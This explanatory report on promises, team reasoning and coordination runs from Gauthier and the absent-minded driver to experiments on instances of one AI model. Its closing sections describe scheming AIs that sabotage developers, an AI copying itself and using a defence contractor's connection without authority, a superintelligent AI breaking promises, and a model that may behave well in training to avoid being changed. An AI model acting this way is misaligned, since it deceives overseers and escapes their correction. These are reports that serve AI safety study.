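Gauthier allows that people may reasonably change their minds when they misjudged the original situation, when circumstances turn out very differently from what they expected, or when their values change. The hitchhiker's safe arrival in town is not new information that would justify changing his mind, because he made his plan for exactly that case.

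It is harder to say what someone should do after a known risk has gone against him. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer gets 5 if he harvests alone. If he and his neighbour help each other, he has an 80 per cent chance of getting 8 and a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing, so he can expect 6.4. She gets 10 if he returns her help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if she never helps him. An assurance that he will return her help only if he is lucky is worth 8 to her on average, so she will refuse it, and he needs to give an unconditional one.

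Suppose he does so and is unlucky. Given the odds he knew, the assurance was a good idea. On Gauthier's earlier view, he should therefore help her. On the 1994 view, he shouldn't, because he now knows that helping will leave him with 0 when he could have had 5 by harvesting alone. But then he couldn't have given the assurance sincerely, and both farmers lose a bargain that was worth making. Gauthier's remedy is again a policy. Over ten such harvests, a farmer who always keeps his word can expect 64, against 50 for one who always works alone, so it can be rational to help even in a bad year.

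On the way to town, the hitchhiker might also learn, unexpectedly, that the driver picks up everyone she finds in the desert and would have taken him whatever he had said. By Gauthier's test he is now free to keep the money, because without the assurance he would have had 1,000 instead of 900. If the promise binds him because it gives her a claim on him, the discovery makes less difference. He can ask her to release him, and she has a better reason than before to agree, but he still owes her 100 until she does.

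## Identical agents that follow one plan

Two exact copies of one agent can predict each other without the skill the driver needed to predict the hitchhiker, because with the same information they will make the same choice. Being alike doesn't help them when a plan requires them to do different things, even though they look like ideal team members.

### When members identify together

In Gold and Sugden's account of circumspect team reasoning, each member identifies with the group independently of the others. That assumption may suit strangers, but two copies facing the same situation would tend to see it the same way. Pacuit and Roy's general model allows for such correlation, though the players in their example identify independently. The calculation below comes from neither source, but it requires only a small change to Gold and Sugden's formula.

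Let ρ be the correlation between one player's identifying and the other's. It is 0 if they identify independently and 1 if each identifies exactly when the other does.

| Who identifies | Probability | ω = 0.4, ρ = 0 | ω = 0.4, ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | ω² + ρω(1 − ω) | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Exactly one | 2(1 − ρ)ω(1 − ω) | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Neither | (1 − ω)² + ρω(1 − ω) | 0.36 | 0.42 |

In the fishing game, compared with mutual defection, the team gains 1 if both players cooperate and loses 0.5 if only one does. The cooperative protocol is therefore at least as good as defection when

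ω² + ρω(1 − ω) − (1 − ρ)ω(1 − ω) ≥ 0.

Dividing by ω and collecting terms gives ω − (1 − 2ρ)(1 − ω) ≥ 0, and so

ω ≥ (1 − 2ρ) / (2 − 2ρ).

The threshold is 1/2 when ρ = 0, 1/3 when ρ = 0.25 and 0 when ρ = 0.5. With any higher correlation, those who identify should cooperate however rare they are. At ω = 0.4, a hundred independent pairs lost 8 overall by cooperating. If ρ is 0.25 instead, 22 of the hundred pairs gain 1 each and 36 lose 0.5 each, so the hundred pairs gain 4 overall.

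Whatever the payoffs, the correlation that removes the threshold equals the threshold for independent players. For example, if the pair valued one-sided exploitation at 1 instead of 2.5, both would be four fifths.

Correlation also brings the *ex ante* viewpoint closer to that of a player who has already identified with the group. The two viewpoints differ in how they count pairs in which only one player identifies, and there are no such pairs when ρ is 1.

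This does not make team reasoning unnecessary. Two copies that always share the team's payoffs could still both defect if each chose only its best reply to what it expected the other to do, just as the two impartial altruists could. To rule that out, they have to compare whole combinations of actions, as team reasoners do, or reason from the fact that they are alike.

### Arguments from similarity

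The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter based what he called superrationality on the similarity between players. He argued that if reason requires one player in a symmetrical game to choose an action, it requires every player to choose it, as Gabriel Istrate explains in *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*. That leaves only the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing. In the fishing game, each player gets 4 if everyone cooperates and 3 if no one does, so a superrational player cooperates.

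Evidential reasoning about a twin requires only that the twin is likely to choose the same action. The player asks what payoff she would expect if she learned that she had chosen a given action. If m is the chance that her twin does the same as she does, her expected payoff is 4m from cooperating and 3m + 5(1 − m) from defecting, so she should cooperate if m is above five sixths. Ainslie's smoker reasons similarly when she treats smoking today as evidence about whether she will smoke tomorrow.

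In the economist John Roemer's theory of Kantian optimisation, a person asks which action she would want everyone to take, and takes it, without predicting what the other player will do. Roemer accepts that the connection with Kant is loose. Critics have called this "voodoo causation" and magical thinking, because the person evaluates her action as if it could determine everybody else's. The criticism is fair if she believes it can, but not if she asks the question as a moral test. Experiments suggest that people often use such a test to judge whether behaviour is moral.

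Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull combine Kantian optimisation with self-interest. Their player gives weight k to what she would get if everyone acted as she does, and 1 − k to what she actually gets. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other fisher cooperates, cooperating is worth 4 to her and defecting is worth 5 − 2k, so cooperating is a best reply once k reaches one half. When k is above three quarters, she does better by cooperating whatever he does. The formula therefore doesn't support Istrate's statement that she defects unless k is 1.

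| Way of reasoning | Outcomes compared | Judged by | What she assumes about the other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superrationality | those where both do the same | her own payoff | he is rational too, so he will reach the same answer |
| Evidential reasoning | all, weighted by the chance of a match | her own payoff | he is very likely to choose as she does |
| Kantian optimisation | those where both do the same | her own payoff | nothing |
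| Team reasoning | all | the team's payoff | he is likely enough to identify with the pair |

All four can lead to cooperation in the fishing game, so they are easy to confuse. They lead to different choices when the best plan gives the players different tasks, as in a game where two people win £10 each only if Player 1 goes left and Player 2 goes right. They also suit different partners. A surgeon and an anaesthetist can reason as a team despite their different training and tasks. But an evidential reasoner might cooperate with a twin she detests, and would defect as soon as she learned that he was less like her than she thought.

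Binmore calls the argument for cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma the "Symmetry Fallacy" and attributes it to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. According to Rasmusen's review of Binmore's *Playing Fair*, he also denies that asking where we would be if everybody behaved that way can justify Kant's principle. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), Binmore recalls his mother asking him much the same question.

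One way to explain the fallacy is that symmetry supports the claim that two rational players will make the same choice, but doesn't show which choice that is. If rational players defect, both will defect, and their choices will still be symmetric. A player can't infer that the other will cooperate just because she would like them both to.

The objection is weaker when the agents are exact copies with the same information. One copy can't cooperate while the other defects, so an argument can ignore those outcomes without leaving out anything that could happen. Causal decision theorists will still say that one copy's choice has no effect on the other's, while functional decision theorists say each copy should choose as if it were choosing for both.

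Team reasoning doesn't depend on how that dispute ends. A team reasoner cooperates because mutual cooperation is best for the pair, and she would do the same with a partner unlike her if he was likely enough to identify with the pair. She does rely on similarity when she estimates that likelihood. If ρ is positive, discovering that she identifies is evidence that her partner does too. This isn't a problem in Bacharach's theory, because she doesn't choose whether to identify. But Sugden holds that people decide whether to endorse team reasoning. If someone endorsed it so that her twin would turn out to have endorsed it too, she would be using the twin argument again, and Binmore's objection would apply to her.

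### Programs that read each other's code

If players can inspect each other's reasoning before they act, they can cooperate without relying on a disputed inference from similarity. In the theory of program equilibrium, each player submits a program to act for her, and each program can read the others' code. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. If both fishers submit it, each gets 4. If one submits a different program, the other's program defects, and she gets at most 3. The program is therefore a best reply to itself, and a selfish player can choose it without team reasoning.

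This method resembles Gold and Sugden's treaty, which binds each nation only once enough others have ratified it. Programs can verify each other's commitment, which people usually can't. But Istrate notes that the method is fragile because the outcome depends on what counts as the same program. If programs must match exactly, two that would always behave alike will defect against each other when one has an extra line of code.

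Istrate uses programs to extend Kantian optimisation to games in which the best outcomes aren't symmetrical. In a Kantian program equilibrium:

- all the players run the same program
- it produces only outcomes that allow no Pareto improvement
- no other program that meets these conditions is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

The effect of requiring every player to run the same program depends on what information the program can use. If it can use each player's number, it can make player 1 defect and player 2 cooperate, so that player 1 always exploits player 2. Istrate proves that if programs can use these numbers freely and share a random draw, Kantian program equilibria are exactly the outcomes that team reasoning could justify, so the requirement excludes none of those outcomes.

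Istrate therefore requires programs to treat the players alike. If a program sometimes has Player 1 exploit Player 2, it must have Player 2 exploit Player 1 equally often. Only the outcomes with the highest average payoff then remain. In the fishing game, that outcome is mutual cooperation, because it averages 4 while taking turns at exploitation averages 2.5. If a lone defector got 8 instead of 5, tossing a coin to decide who exploits whom would also average 4, and the program could use either. With this restriction, Kantian program equilibria are a proper subset of team-reasoning equilibria.

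That doesn't make any particular team less strict than a Kantian. Istrate counts an outcome as a team-reasoning equilibrium if it maximises *some* team payoff function that respects Pareto improvements, even one that favours exploitation. A team whose goal is already the average payoff also rejects exploitation in the fishing game. The theorem is better read as a proposal that the group's goal should not favour a member just because of the number assigned to her.

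### Two doors

Being alike helps copies when they need to make the same choice. Team reasoning doesn't determine which side two people should take when they meet in a corridor, but exact copies that settled the matter in the same arbitrary way would always match. Two people who choose at random match half the time, and three people choosing at random between two options all match only a quarter of the time.

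The advantage disappears when copies need to differ. Suppose two copies win a prize only if they leave a room by different doors. If both follow the rule "take the left door", they always fail. If each independently takes the left door with probability p, they succeed with probability

2p(1 − p),

which is never more than one half. Even that requires their random choices to be independent, because copies that used the same random numbers would fail every time.

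The copies may identify with the pair, know what is best for it and trust each other completely, but neither knows which part of the plan is its own. This difficulty doesn't appear in ordinary games because the players are labelled "Player 1" and "Player 2". With those labels, the copies can always succeed by following the rule that Player 1 goes left and Player 2 goes right.

The copies need a signal that differs between them, since they will respond identically to one they both see in the same way. If they can communicate, they can create such a signal by each tossing a coin and reporting the result. If the results differ, the copy with heads goes left and the other goes right. If the results match, they toss again. If they have only one exchange and choose at random when the results match, they succeed three quarters of the time. Allowing up to three exchanges raises this to fifteen sixteenths.

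The problem gets worse in larger groups. In Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma, twenty people may each send in their name, and a person wins a prize only if nobody else does. If they all follow the same rule independently, the best rule is to send a name with probability 1/20, and somebody then wins only about 38 per cent of the time. Istrate gives a program that always produces a winner. The players are numbered, and each one draws a random number from 0 to 19 and shares it with the others. They add up the draws and divide by 20, and the remainder determines who sends a name. Everybody runs the same program and has the same chance of winning, but each player needs her own number to know whether she should act.

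### A driver who does not know which member he is

One person can face the same problem at different times if he can't tell those times apart. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe an absent-minded driver going home from a bar. He lives off the second exit of the highway, and getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he has to stay at a motel, which is worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

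Piccione and Rubinstein mention an earlier reading of such problems, from Isbell in 1957, in which the decision-maker is an organisation whose agents share the same interests and act at different moments. On this reading the driver is a team of two. If its members knew their roles, the first would continue, the second would exit, and the team would get 4. Since they don't, the team needs one rule for both. If each member continues with probability p, the team can expect

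4p(1 − p) + p².

Always exiting is worth 0, always continuing is worth 1, and tossing a coin is worth 1.25. The best rule is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

The dispute concerns what the driver should think when he reaches an intersection. In 90 trips under this plan, he would reach the first intersection 90 times and the second 60 times, so he puts the chance that he is at the first at 60 per cent. Suppose he can now choose a new rule for this intersection and any later one. He does best by continuing with probability 1/3, which he values at 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. Yet he has learned nothing unexpected, and his preferences haven't changed. If he revised his plan this way on every trip, his average payoff would fall from 4/3 to 1.

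Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox. The only rule such a driver would not want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of only about 1.19.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the driver's considerations change at the intersection but that there is no inconsistency. In their view, he can decide only what to do where he is, so he should take his behaviour at the other intersection as given. Exiting now has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, where 2 is the value of reaching the second intersection and following the plan there. He therefore has no reason to depart from the plan.

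In their response, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) ask why the driver should think that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. This is the twin argument again, with the driver's later self as the twin.

A second disagreement is about how the driver should estimate where he is. He could give equal weight to every trip instead of every visit to an intersection. Of his 90 trips, 30 end at the first exit and 60 include both intersections. If he splits the weight of those 60 evenly between the two intersections, the chance that he is at the first is two thirds. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) formally defines both methods.

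The next table shows the probability of continuing that the driver would settle on under each combination of views. Aumann and colleagues defend the first figure in the top row, and Piccione and Rubinstein derive the second. The third comes from a commenter on *The Absent Minded Driver*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bottom row applies the same reasoning to beliefs that count trips.

| | His choice settles only this intersection | This one and any later one | Both, even one he has already passed |
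|---|---|---|---|
| He counts visits | 2/3 | 4/9 | about 0.53 |
| He counts trips | about 0.74 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The driver's original plan remains his best choice in two cases. In one, he counts visits and treats the other intersection as beyond his control, as a causal decision theorist would. In the other, he counts trips and assumes his choice settles what happens at both intersections, as Hofstadter's player would. Each view of similarity therefore supports the plan under only one of the two counting methods.

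The commenter explains that the figure of 0.53 is wrong because it counts a trip through both intersections twice. The driver makes two decisions on such a trip but receives only one payoff. A similar double count made cooperation look too attractive to people in the fishing game who had already identified with the group.

One question in the post is why the driver doesn't simply remember or recompute his plan and carry it out, without estimating where he is. Bacharach's *ex ante* viewpoint leads to the same advice. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) also argues that this viewpoint suits AI and team agents better, and adds that it avoids inventing beliefs about situations the plan never reaches. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) proves that the two viewpoints lead to the same equilibria in a bargaining game where one side is absent-minded.

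Piccione and Rubinstein agree that the driver should commit to the original plan, but they disagree with Aumann and colleagues about whether reasoning at the intersection must, on its own, support that plan.

The disagreement matters more if the driver can't randomise. His best plan is then to always continue, which is worth 1. When he reaches an intersection under this plan, he is equally likely to be at either. If he takes his behaviour at the other as given, exiting is worth 2, so he should abandon the plan even under the approach of Aumann and colleagues. But if both timeslices reason this way, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0.

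An earlier section noted that changing one member's part can't improve a team's best protocol, but this holds only if the team could also have adopted the changed protocol. Here the result would improve if one member exited while the other continued. Itzhak Gilboa models the driver as two agents, either of whom may come first, and in his game this arrangement is an equilibrium worth 2. The driver can't use it, because he has no way to tell only one of his timeslices to exit. Individuals with the team's payoffs would desert the plan, since deviating alone improves the result. Team reasoners would keep to it, because they compare only rules that they can all follow.

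Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver has nothing to help him keep track of which intersections he has passed. If he could put a coin on the dashboard as he passed the first one, each timeslice would know which intersection it was at, and the best plan would have an expected payoff of 4 instead of 4/3.

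## Instances of one AI model: coordination and promises

An AI company can run many instances of one language model at the same time. The instances share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but each has its own context (the text it is working from) and often no memory of what the others have done. Like the absent-minded driver's timeslices, they follow one rule without knowing what the rest of the team has chosen. Companies also regularly replace their models, so a model that makes a promise may be gone when the promise is due.

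It is therefore unclear what counts as one agent. According to Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), a proposal for how companies could make believable offers to their models, the agent might be the weights, an instance with a particular prompt, or a larger system of many instances. An instance is a little like a timeslice of a person, and the weights are a little like the person over time. Researchers who study AI instances rarely discuss team reasoning, so the links to it below are this report's inferences from their work.

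### Guessing what a signal means

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether language models can coordinate with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on anything beforehand. In their main game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and a wall hides it from Bob. The two always receive the same payoff. Alice can:

- end the game, which pays 1
- remove the wall at a cost of 5, so that Bob sees the animal, names it and earns 10, a net payoff of 5
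- leave the wall up and send a free signal, by having a light on or off.

If Bob sees only the light, he can guess or decline to guess. His payoff is 10 for a right guess, −10 for a wrong one, and 0.5 for declining.

"On means cat" and "on means dog" would each earn 10 if the players shared the convention, but neither has an advantage over the other. If c is the chance that Bob reads the light as Alice intends, signalling is worth 10c − 10(1 − c), or 20c − 10, which beats the safe 5 only if c is above three quarters. Without a shared convention, Bob has to guess, so c is one half and signalling is worth nothing. A team reasoner would see that the two best protocols tie, and that removing the wall is the best protocol both players can identify. Hayler and colleagues also treat removing the wall as the best strategy, although they don't calculate this threshold.

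Researchers asked several models for a move 100 times from the same position. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. Three other models always turned the light on, whichever animal they saw, so Bob could not use the light to identify the animal. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy. When different models played together, they scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice concluded that "on" usually meant "cat", while GPT-5.2 as Bob interpreted it as naturally meaning "dog".

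Coordination got worse when Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical instance of themselves. If a model had a settled idea of the natural signal, this information should have helped, because both instances could rely on that signal. GPT-5.2 now removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of the animal. When the two smaller models saw a dog, they removed the wall about 50 per cent of the time, down from more than 95 per cent. The models also became more willing to guess when playing Bob.

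The previous section noted that exact copies with the same information would answer an arbitrary question the same way. These instances don't meet that condition, because one has to choose a signal and the other has to interpret it, and a model's answers also vary from one run to the next. Knowing that a partner is identical helps only if the model is consistent across both roles. Gemini 3 Pro was consistent and always used "on" for "cat", so it coordinated well with itself, but the same convention made it fail with GPT-5.2.

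The experiment does not show why the models failed. Hayler and colleagues acknowledge that a model might reason badly about its partner's beliefs or might not notice that no convention exists. Results for newer models are mixed. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

In another version, models wrote programs that specified what both players would do, which makes each program a protocol in Bacharach's sense. Programs written separately by the same model often worked well on their own but clashed with one another. For example, some paired "cat" with "on" because they treated each as the first of its pair, while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and paired "cat" with "off".

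Hayler and colleagues' remedy is a short instruction that all developers could give their agents, telling them not to rely on arbitrary conventions or on roles that could just as well be reversed. With this instruction, the models consistently removed the wall. It reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, but it discouraged agents from developing a convention in games that gave them time to do so. The instruction is rather like general advice that a director gives every team member before anyone knows the task.

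One of the other games resembles Hi-Lo. Agents could match on the lever with the highest payoff, 1.01, or on one marked with a big red arrow. Among the models that wrote programs, only Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the 1.01 lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Team reasoning favours the 1.01 lever, but so does level-1 reasoning, so Gemini's choice doesn't show which it used. Choosing the arrow isn't obviously foolish, since an agent that expects its partner to notice the arrow first gives up very little by choosing it.

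### Matching by habit

Instances can also match because they share habits. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some participants just picked an answer, some guessed what another person would pick, and others tried to give the same answer as a partner.

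Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. The researchers measured agreement by the chance that two randomly chosen answers match. If 60 of the 90 runs give one answer and 30 give another, that chance is about 55 per cent. They then multiplied the chance by the number of options, so that questions with more options didn't look harder than they were.

The "pick" instruction gives nobody a reason to match, so any agreement must come from shared tendencies. The models agreed more than people did under this instruction, but their advantage narrowed when the instruction was to guess or to coordinate, and people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions. This suggests that the models succeeded more through habits they already shared and people more through efforts to coordinate.

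Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups because their answers varied less. Extra reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose whichever option came first in a randomly ordered list, which works only if both instances see the options in the same order. A shared instruction helped more. When Aharon and colleagues asked the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans, they agreed with each other at least as much as people did on both sets of questions.

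Aharon and colleagues mention team reasoning as one theory of how people coordinate, but their main results don't distinguish it from the alternatives.

### Contributing whatever the risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out that when copies of one model fill every position in a game, a fixed rule can produce the same behaviour as careful reasoning about the stakes, so they varied the stakes. In their game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the total reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p.

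An equal share of the target is 20 units per player. The table compares the two main plans by the average number of units each player keeps.

| Chance of catastrophe if the pool falls short | Everyone contributes 20 | Nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 4 |

The group does best by contributing nothing when the risk p is below one half, and by contributing just enough to reach the target when p is above one half. But contributing nothing is an equilibrium at every level of risk short of certainty, since one player can't reach the target alone. At high risk, team reasoning would therefore explain why everybody contributes, when best-reply reasoning doesn't determine whether they will. A habit of paying an equal share would produce the same behaviour. At low risk, a team reasoner would keep her money, while someone with that habit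 would still pay.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When playing with their own copies, four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk and every unit contributed was lost. Huynh and colleagues note that concern for the group can't explain these zero-risk contributions.

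The pattern didn't change when neutral wording replaced phrases that might have led the models to take reaching the target as the group's goal, such as the statement that the group "must" reach it. Telling models that only their own final payoff mattered reduced most contributions at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which plan paid more at each level of risk, but they went on contributing the same amount.

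The models also adapted poorly to their partners. When five scripted players always contributed nothing, the model could not reach the target alone, and when all five always contributed 4, they reached it without help. The best response in both cases was to contribute nothing, but no model consistently did so. Contributing exactly equal shares also leaves no margin for error. If one of six players skips the last payment, the pool ends at 118 and misses the target. With a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, the other five players then keep an average of 2 units each instead of 20, and the one who skipped keeps an average of 2.2.

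This experiment is the most informative of the three about team reasoning, because it gives evidence that such reasoning does not explain these models' contributions. None of the three gives evidence that a model reasons as a team member. Models are also trained on a great deal of text about games such as Hi-Lo, so they may choose "high" because people do.

A better test would have two instances play the earlier game with two indistinguishable tens and one nine, listing the options in a different order for each instance. A habit of choosing the first option wouldn't help the instances match, and only a team reasoner would have reason to choose the nine, unless the model simply tends to pick the odd one out. To check for that, experimenters could ask other instances to pick an option without trying to match anyone.

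### Promises that no later instance can keep

Even a well-chosen plan achieves nothing if it never reaches the instance that has to carry it out. In *Empty Commitments* (2026), Tang, Shen and colleagues study chatbots that promise to do something later. A chatbot may say "I will remind you tomorrow" although it won't run again until the user writes. Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or set-up could carry it out, and they distinguish three reasons:

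- The agent lacks the means, as when it offers to email a summary but has no email tool.
- The agent won't be running at the right time and can't schedule anything.
- Somebody else has to act, and the agent has no way to ask them.

A promise can also fail when the agent has the right tool but doesn't use it, or when it says it has set a reminder but hasn't.

Tang and colleagues gave 293 requests to four small open models, in set-ups with different tools. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9 per cent of their replies failed in one of these ways. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model, failed in 4.4 per cent, though it also judged the replies, including its own. It did better mainly by declining or asking questions, and it still sometimes made a promise without using the tool it needed to keep it. Telling the small models when they would run nearly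 halved their failures when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler.

In Gold's account of willpower, a person's first timeslice stores a plan in memory for later ones to follow. Parfit's hitchhiker likewise remembers in town the promise he made in the desert. An AI instance with no memory or scheduler can't carry a plan forward this way, however sincere its promise sounds.

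The third kind of failure rests on a standard principle that one agent can't directly commit another. If each instance is a separate agent, the principle rules out every promise about what a later instance will do. Tang and colleagues apply it less strictly. They count "I'll remember next time" as a promise the agent can keep if it has a memory tool and uses it, so in effect they treat instances connected by a memory as one agent. This seems right for most practical purposes, because the user cares whether something remembers her shellfish allergy, not whether the same individual does.

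### Who may cancel a promise

Only the driver who rescued the hitchhiker, not another motorist, could release him from his promise. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether AI assistants respect this limit. An assistant in a company chat promises an employee, Alice, that it will book a room once an agenda is final, and someone later cancels. Wei and colleagues hold that only Alice, someone she has named, or someone authorised by company policy has the standing to cancel, and that seniority alone isn't enough.

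An assistant can wrongly drop the promise because someone without standing told it to, or wrongly carry it out after Alice has released it. The researchers also tested a third situation, in which Alice cancels and a colleague then says to go ahead after all. The table gives error rates in per cent when the company had stated no policy.

| Model | Acted after Alice cancelled directly | Dropped the promise, without asking her, on the word of someone without standing | Acted when a colleague reversed Alice's cancellation |
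|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69 | 18 | 94 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 39 | 19 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 61 | 67 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 64 | 72 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8 | 58 | 72 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 28 | 8 |

Some of the errors in the middle column were ordinary forgetting. Llama dropped 64 per cent of promises that nobody had cancelled, so its 61 per cent in that column isn't evidence of deference. The larger models did defer when a colleague directly cancelled a promise. Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 per cent of these cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83 per cent.

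The two mistakes needed different remedies. A paragraph explaining who could cancel a promise led the larger models to check with Alice, but it didn't stop the smaller ones from acting on promises she had cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B would acknowledge her cancellation and then book the room a few messages later. Reminding models whom they owed the promise to made this second mistake more common in three of the four models tested. Only a record of whether the promise was still in force made it less common. When the models kept this record themselves, four of five stopped making the mistake. For GPT-6 Luna, adding the record to the policy raised the share of fully correct responses from 49 to 83 per cent.

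The researchers wrote the original promise and inserted it into the chat, so every model inherited a promise it had never made. Under Wei and colleagues' rule, what an instance should do with an inherited promise depends on the person with the claim, so the instance can apply the rule without first settling whether it is the same agent that made the promise.

### Agreements with an AI system

Larger agreements make it harder to leave the agent's identity open. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is about AI systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have a good chance of seizing power. It suggests offering such a system a donation to a foundation that would look after its interests. In exchange, the system would reveal its true aims, stop sabotaging research or report security weaknesses.

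Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the difficulty that an agreement with one instance may not bind the others. Redwood Research proposes several ways to inform other instances of the deal. The instance that negotiates could write a summary for developers to place at the start of later prompts, much like a note left for a later timeslice. Developers could also train the model on documents about the deal, which would change the weights and so could reach every later instance. Both methods could tell an instance what was agreed, but neither guarantees that it will see the agreement as its own. Redwood Research also acknowledges that an AI may be fragmented, scheming in some contexts and only chasing rewards in others.

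Transformer also reports an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, sometimes offering to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted the offer more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid. But the offer of money changed Claude's behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish did. A high acceptance rate wouldn't amount to a collective agreement, because an instance that accepts doesn't commit one that refuses.

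Forethought proposes that a company keep the weights of every model it has deployed, so that it can compensate the model later. If the company had deceived an instance in an experiment, it would also keep the prompt and context, so that it could deal with the system in the state in which it made its decision. The company could do this without identifying the right individual. It would preserve two of the three candidates at fairly low cost, but would still have to decide which of them to pay.

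In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) approach the question through the law. They imagine an assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home's internet connection. Three months later, federal agents discover that the network has been using a defence contractor's connection, and nobody can establish which AI authorised it. The assistant and its copies might count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

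In Arbel and colleagues' terms, thin identification connects an AI's action to a responsible human. Thick identification picks out AI agents themselves, as lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can give them incentives. A penalty on the wrong unit won't deter the one that did the harm.

Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and it would act only through a secure digital certificate. An AI manager could share parts of that authority with other AIs. Since the company could lose its money and computing power through a mistake, the manager would have good reason to share authority only with AIs with the same goals. Companies that chose badly would eventually run out of resources. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents, even if each contains many instances.

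An A-corp would also be a debtor that outlasts the instance that signed the contract. But the argument relies on competition to weed out incoherent companies, which may happen only after they have done much harm. Shared goals don't guarantee a shared plan either. Alice and Bob had the same payoffs in the game with the cat and dog and still misread each other's signals.

### Whether a later version would keep its word

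An AI might also have to keep a promise after its abilities have greatly increased. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online essay from If Anyone Builds It by researchers at the institute MIRI, considers an AI that promises people a share of what it later controls if they let it become superintelligent. The essay argues that people should refuse, for two reasons. First, people often keep promises even when it doesn't benefit them because evolution gave them a general dislike of cheating, and training is unlikely to produce the same instinct in an AI. Second, nobody could punish the AI for breaking its word once it is superintelligent.

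The essay adds that the weaker AI is best regarded as a different person from the stronger one. The weaker AI may sincerely want to bind its successor but be unable to, just as few adults feel obliged to keep promises they made at age four.

This is the hitchhiker's problem, except that the driver can't read faces. According to the essay, people can't yet tell which AIs would honour an agreement after becoming much more intelligent, so an AI gains nothing by being one that would. Agents that could inspect each other's reasoning would be better placed to make such agreements. MIRI researchers designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs, an advantage over programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

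Redwood Research largely accepts the pessimistic view of powerful AIs, and the essay concedes that weaker ones may keep deals, so the two disagree less than their titles suggest. Under Redwood Research's proposal, the AI would often help first and receive most of its payment only once people could check what it had done. This would put people in the hitchhiker's position, having received the benefit before paying for it. Redwood Research therefore thinks the main obstacle is making *human* promises believable, especially since researchers routinely deceive AIs in tests.

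An early AI's willingness to make a deal with people may also depend on whether it counts its successors as part of "us". If it expects them to share its goals, it could leave them to pursue those goals. If it cares mainly about itself, or expects later versions to have different goals, it gains little from their success, and a deal looks more attractive.

Some evidence suggests that current models take their successors into account. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that its actions might influence training and so shape later models. They noticed this while reviewing tests of the model at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. For instance, the model considered that misbehaving now could make similar behaviour more likely in future. It seemed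 to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but an AI with harmful goals could reason the same way and behave well in training only to avoid being changed. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit developed from the model's attempts during training to work out what would earn rewards.

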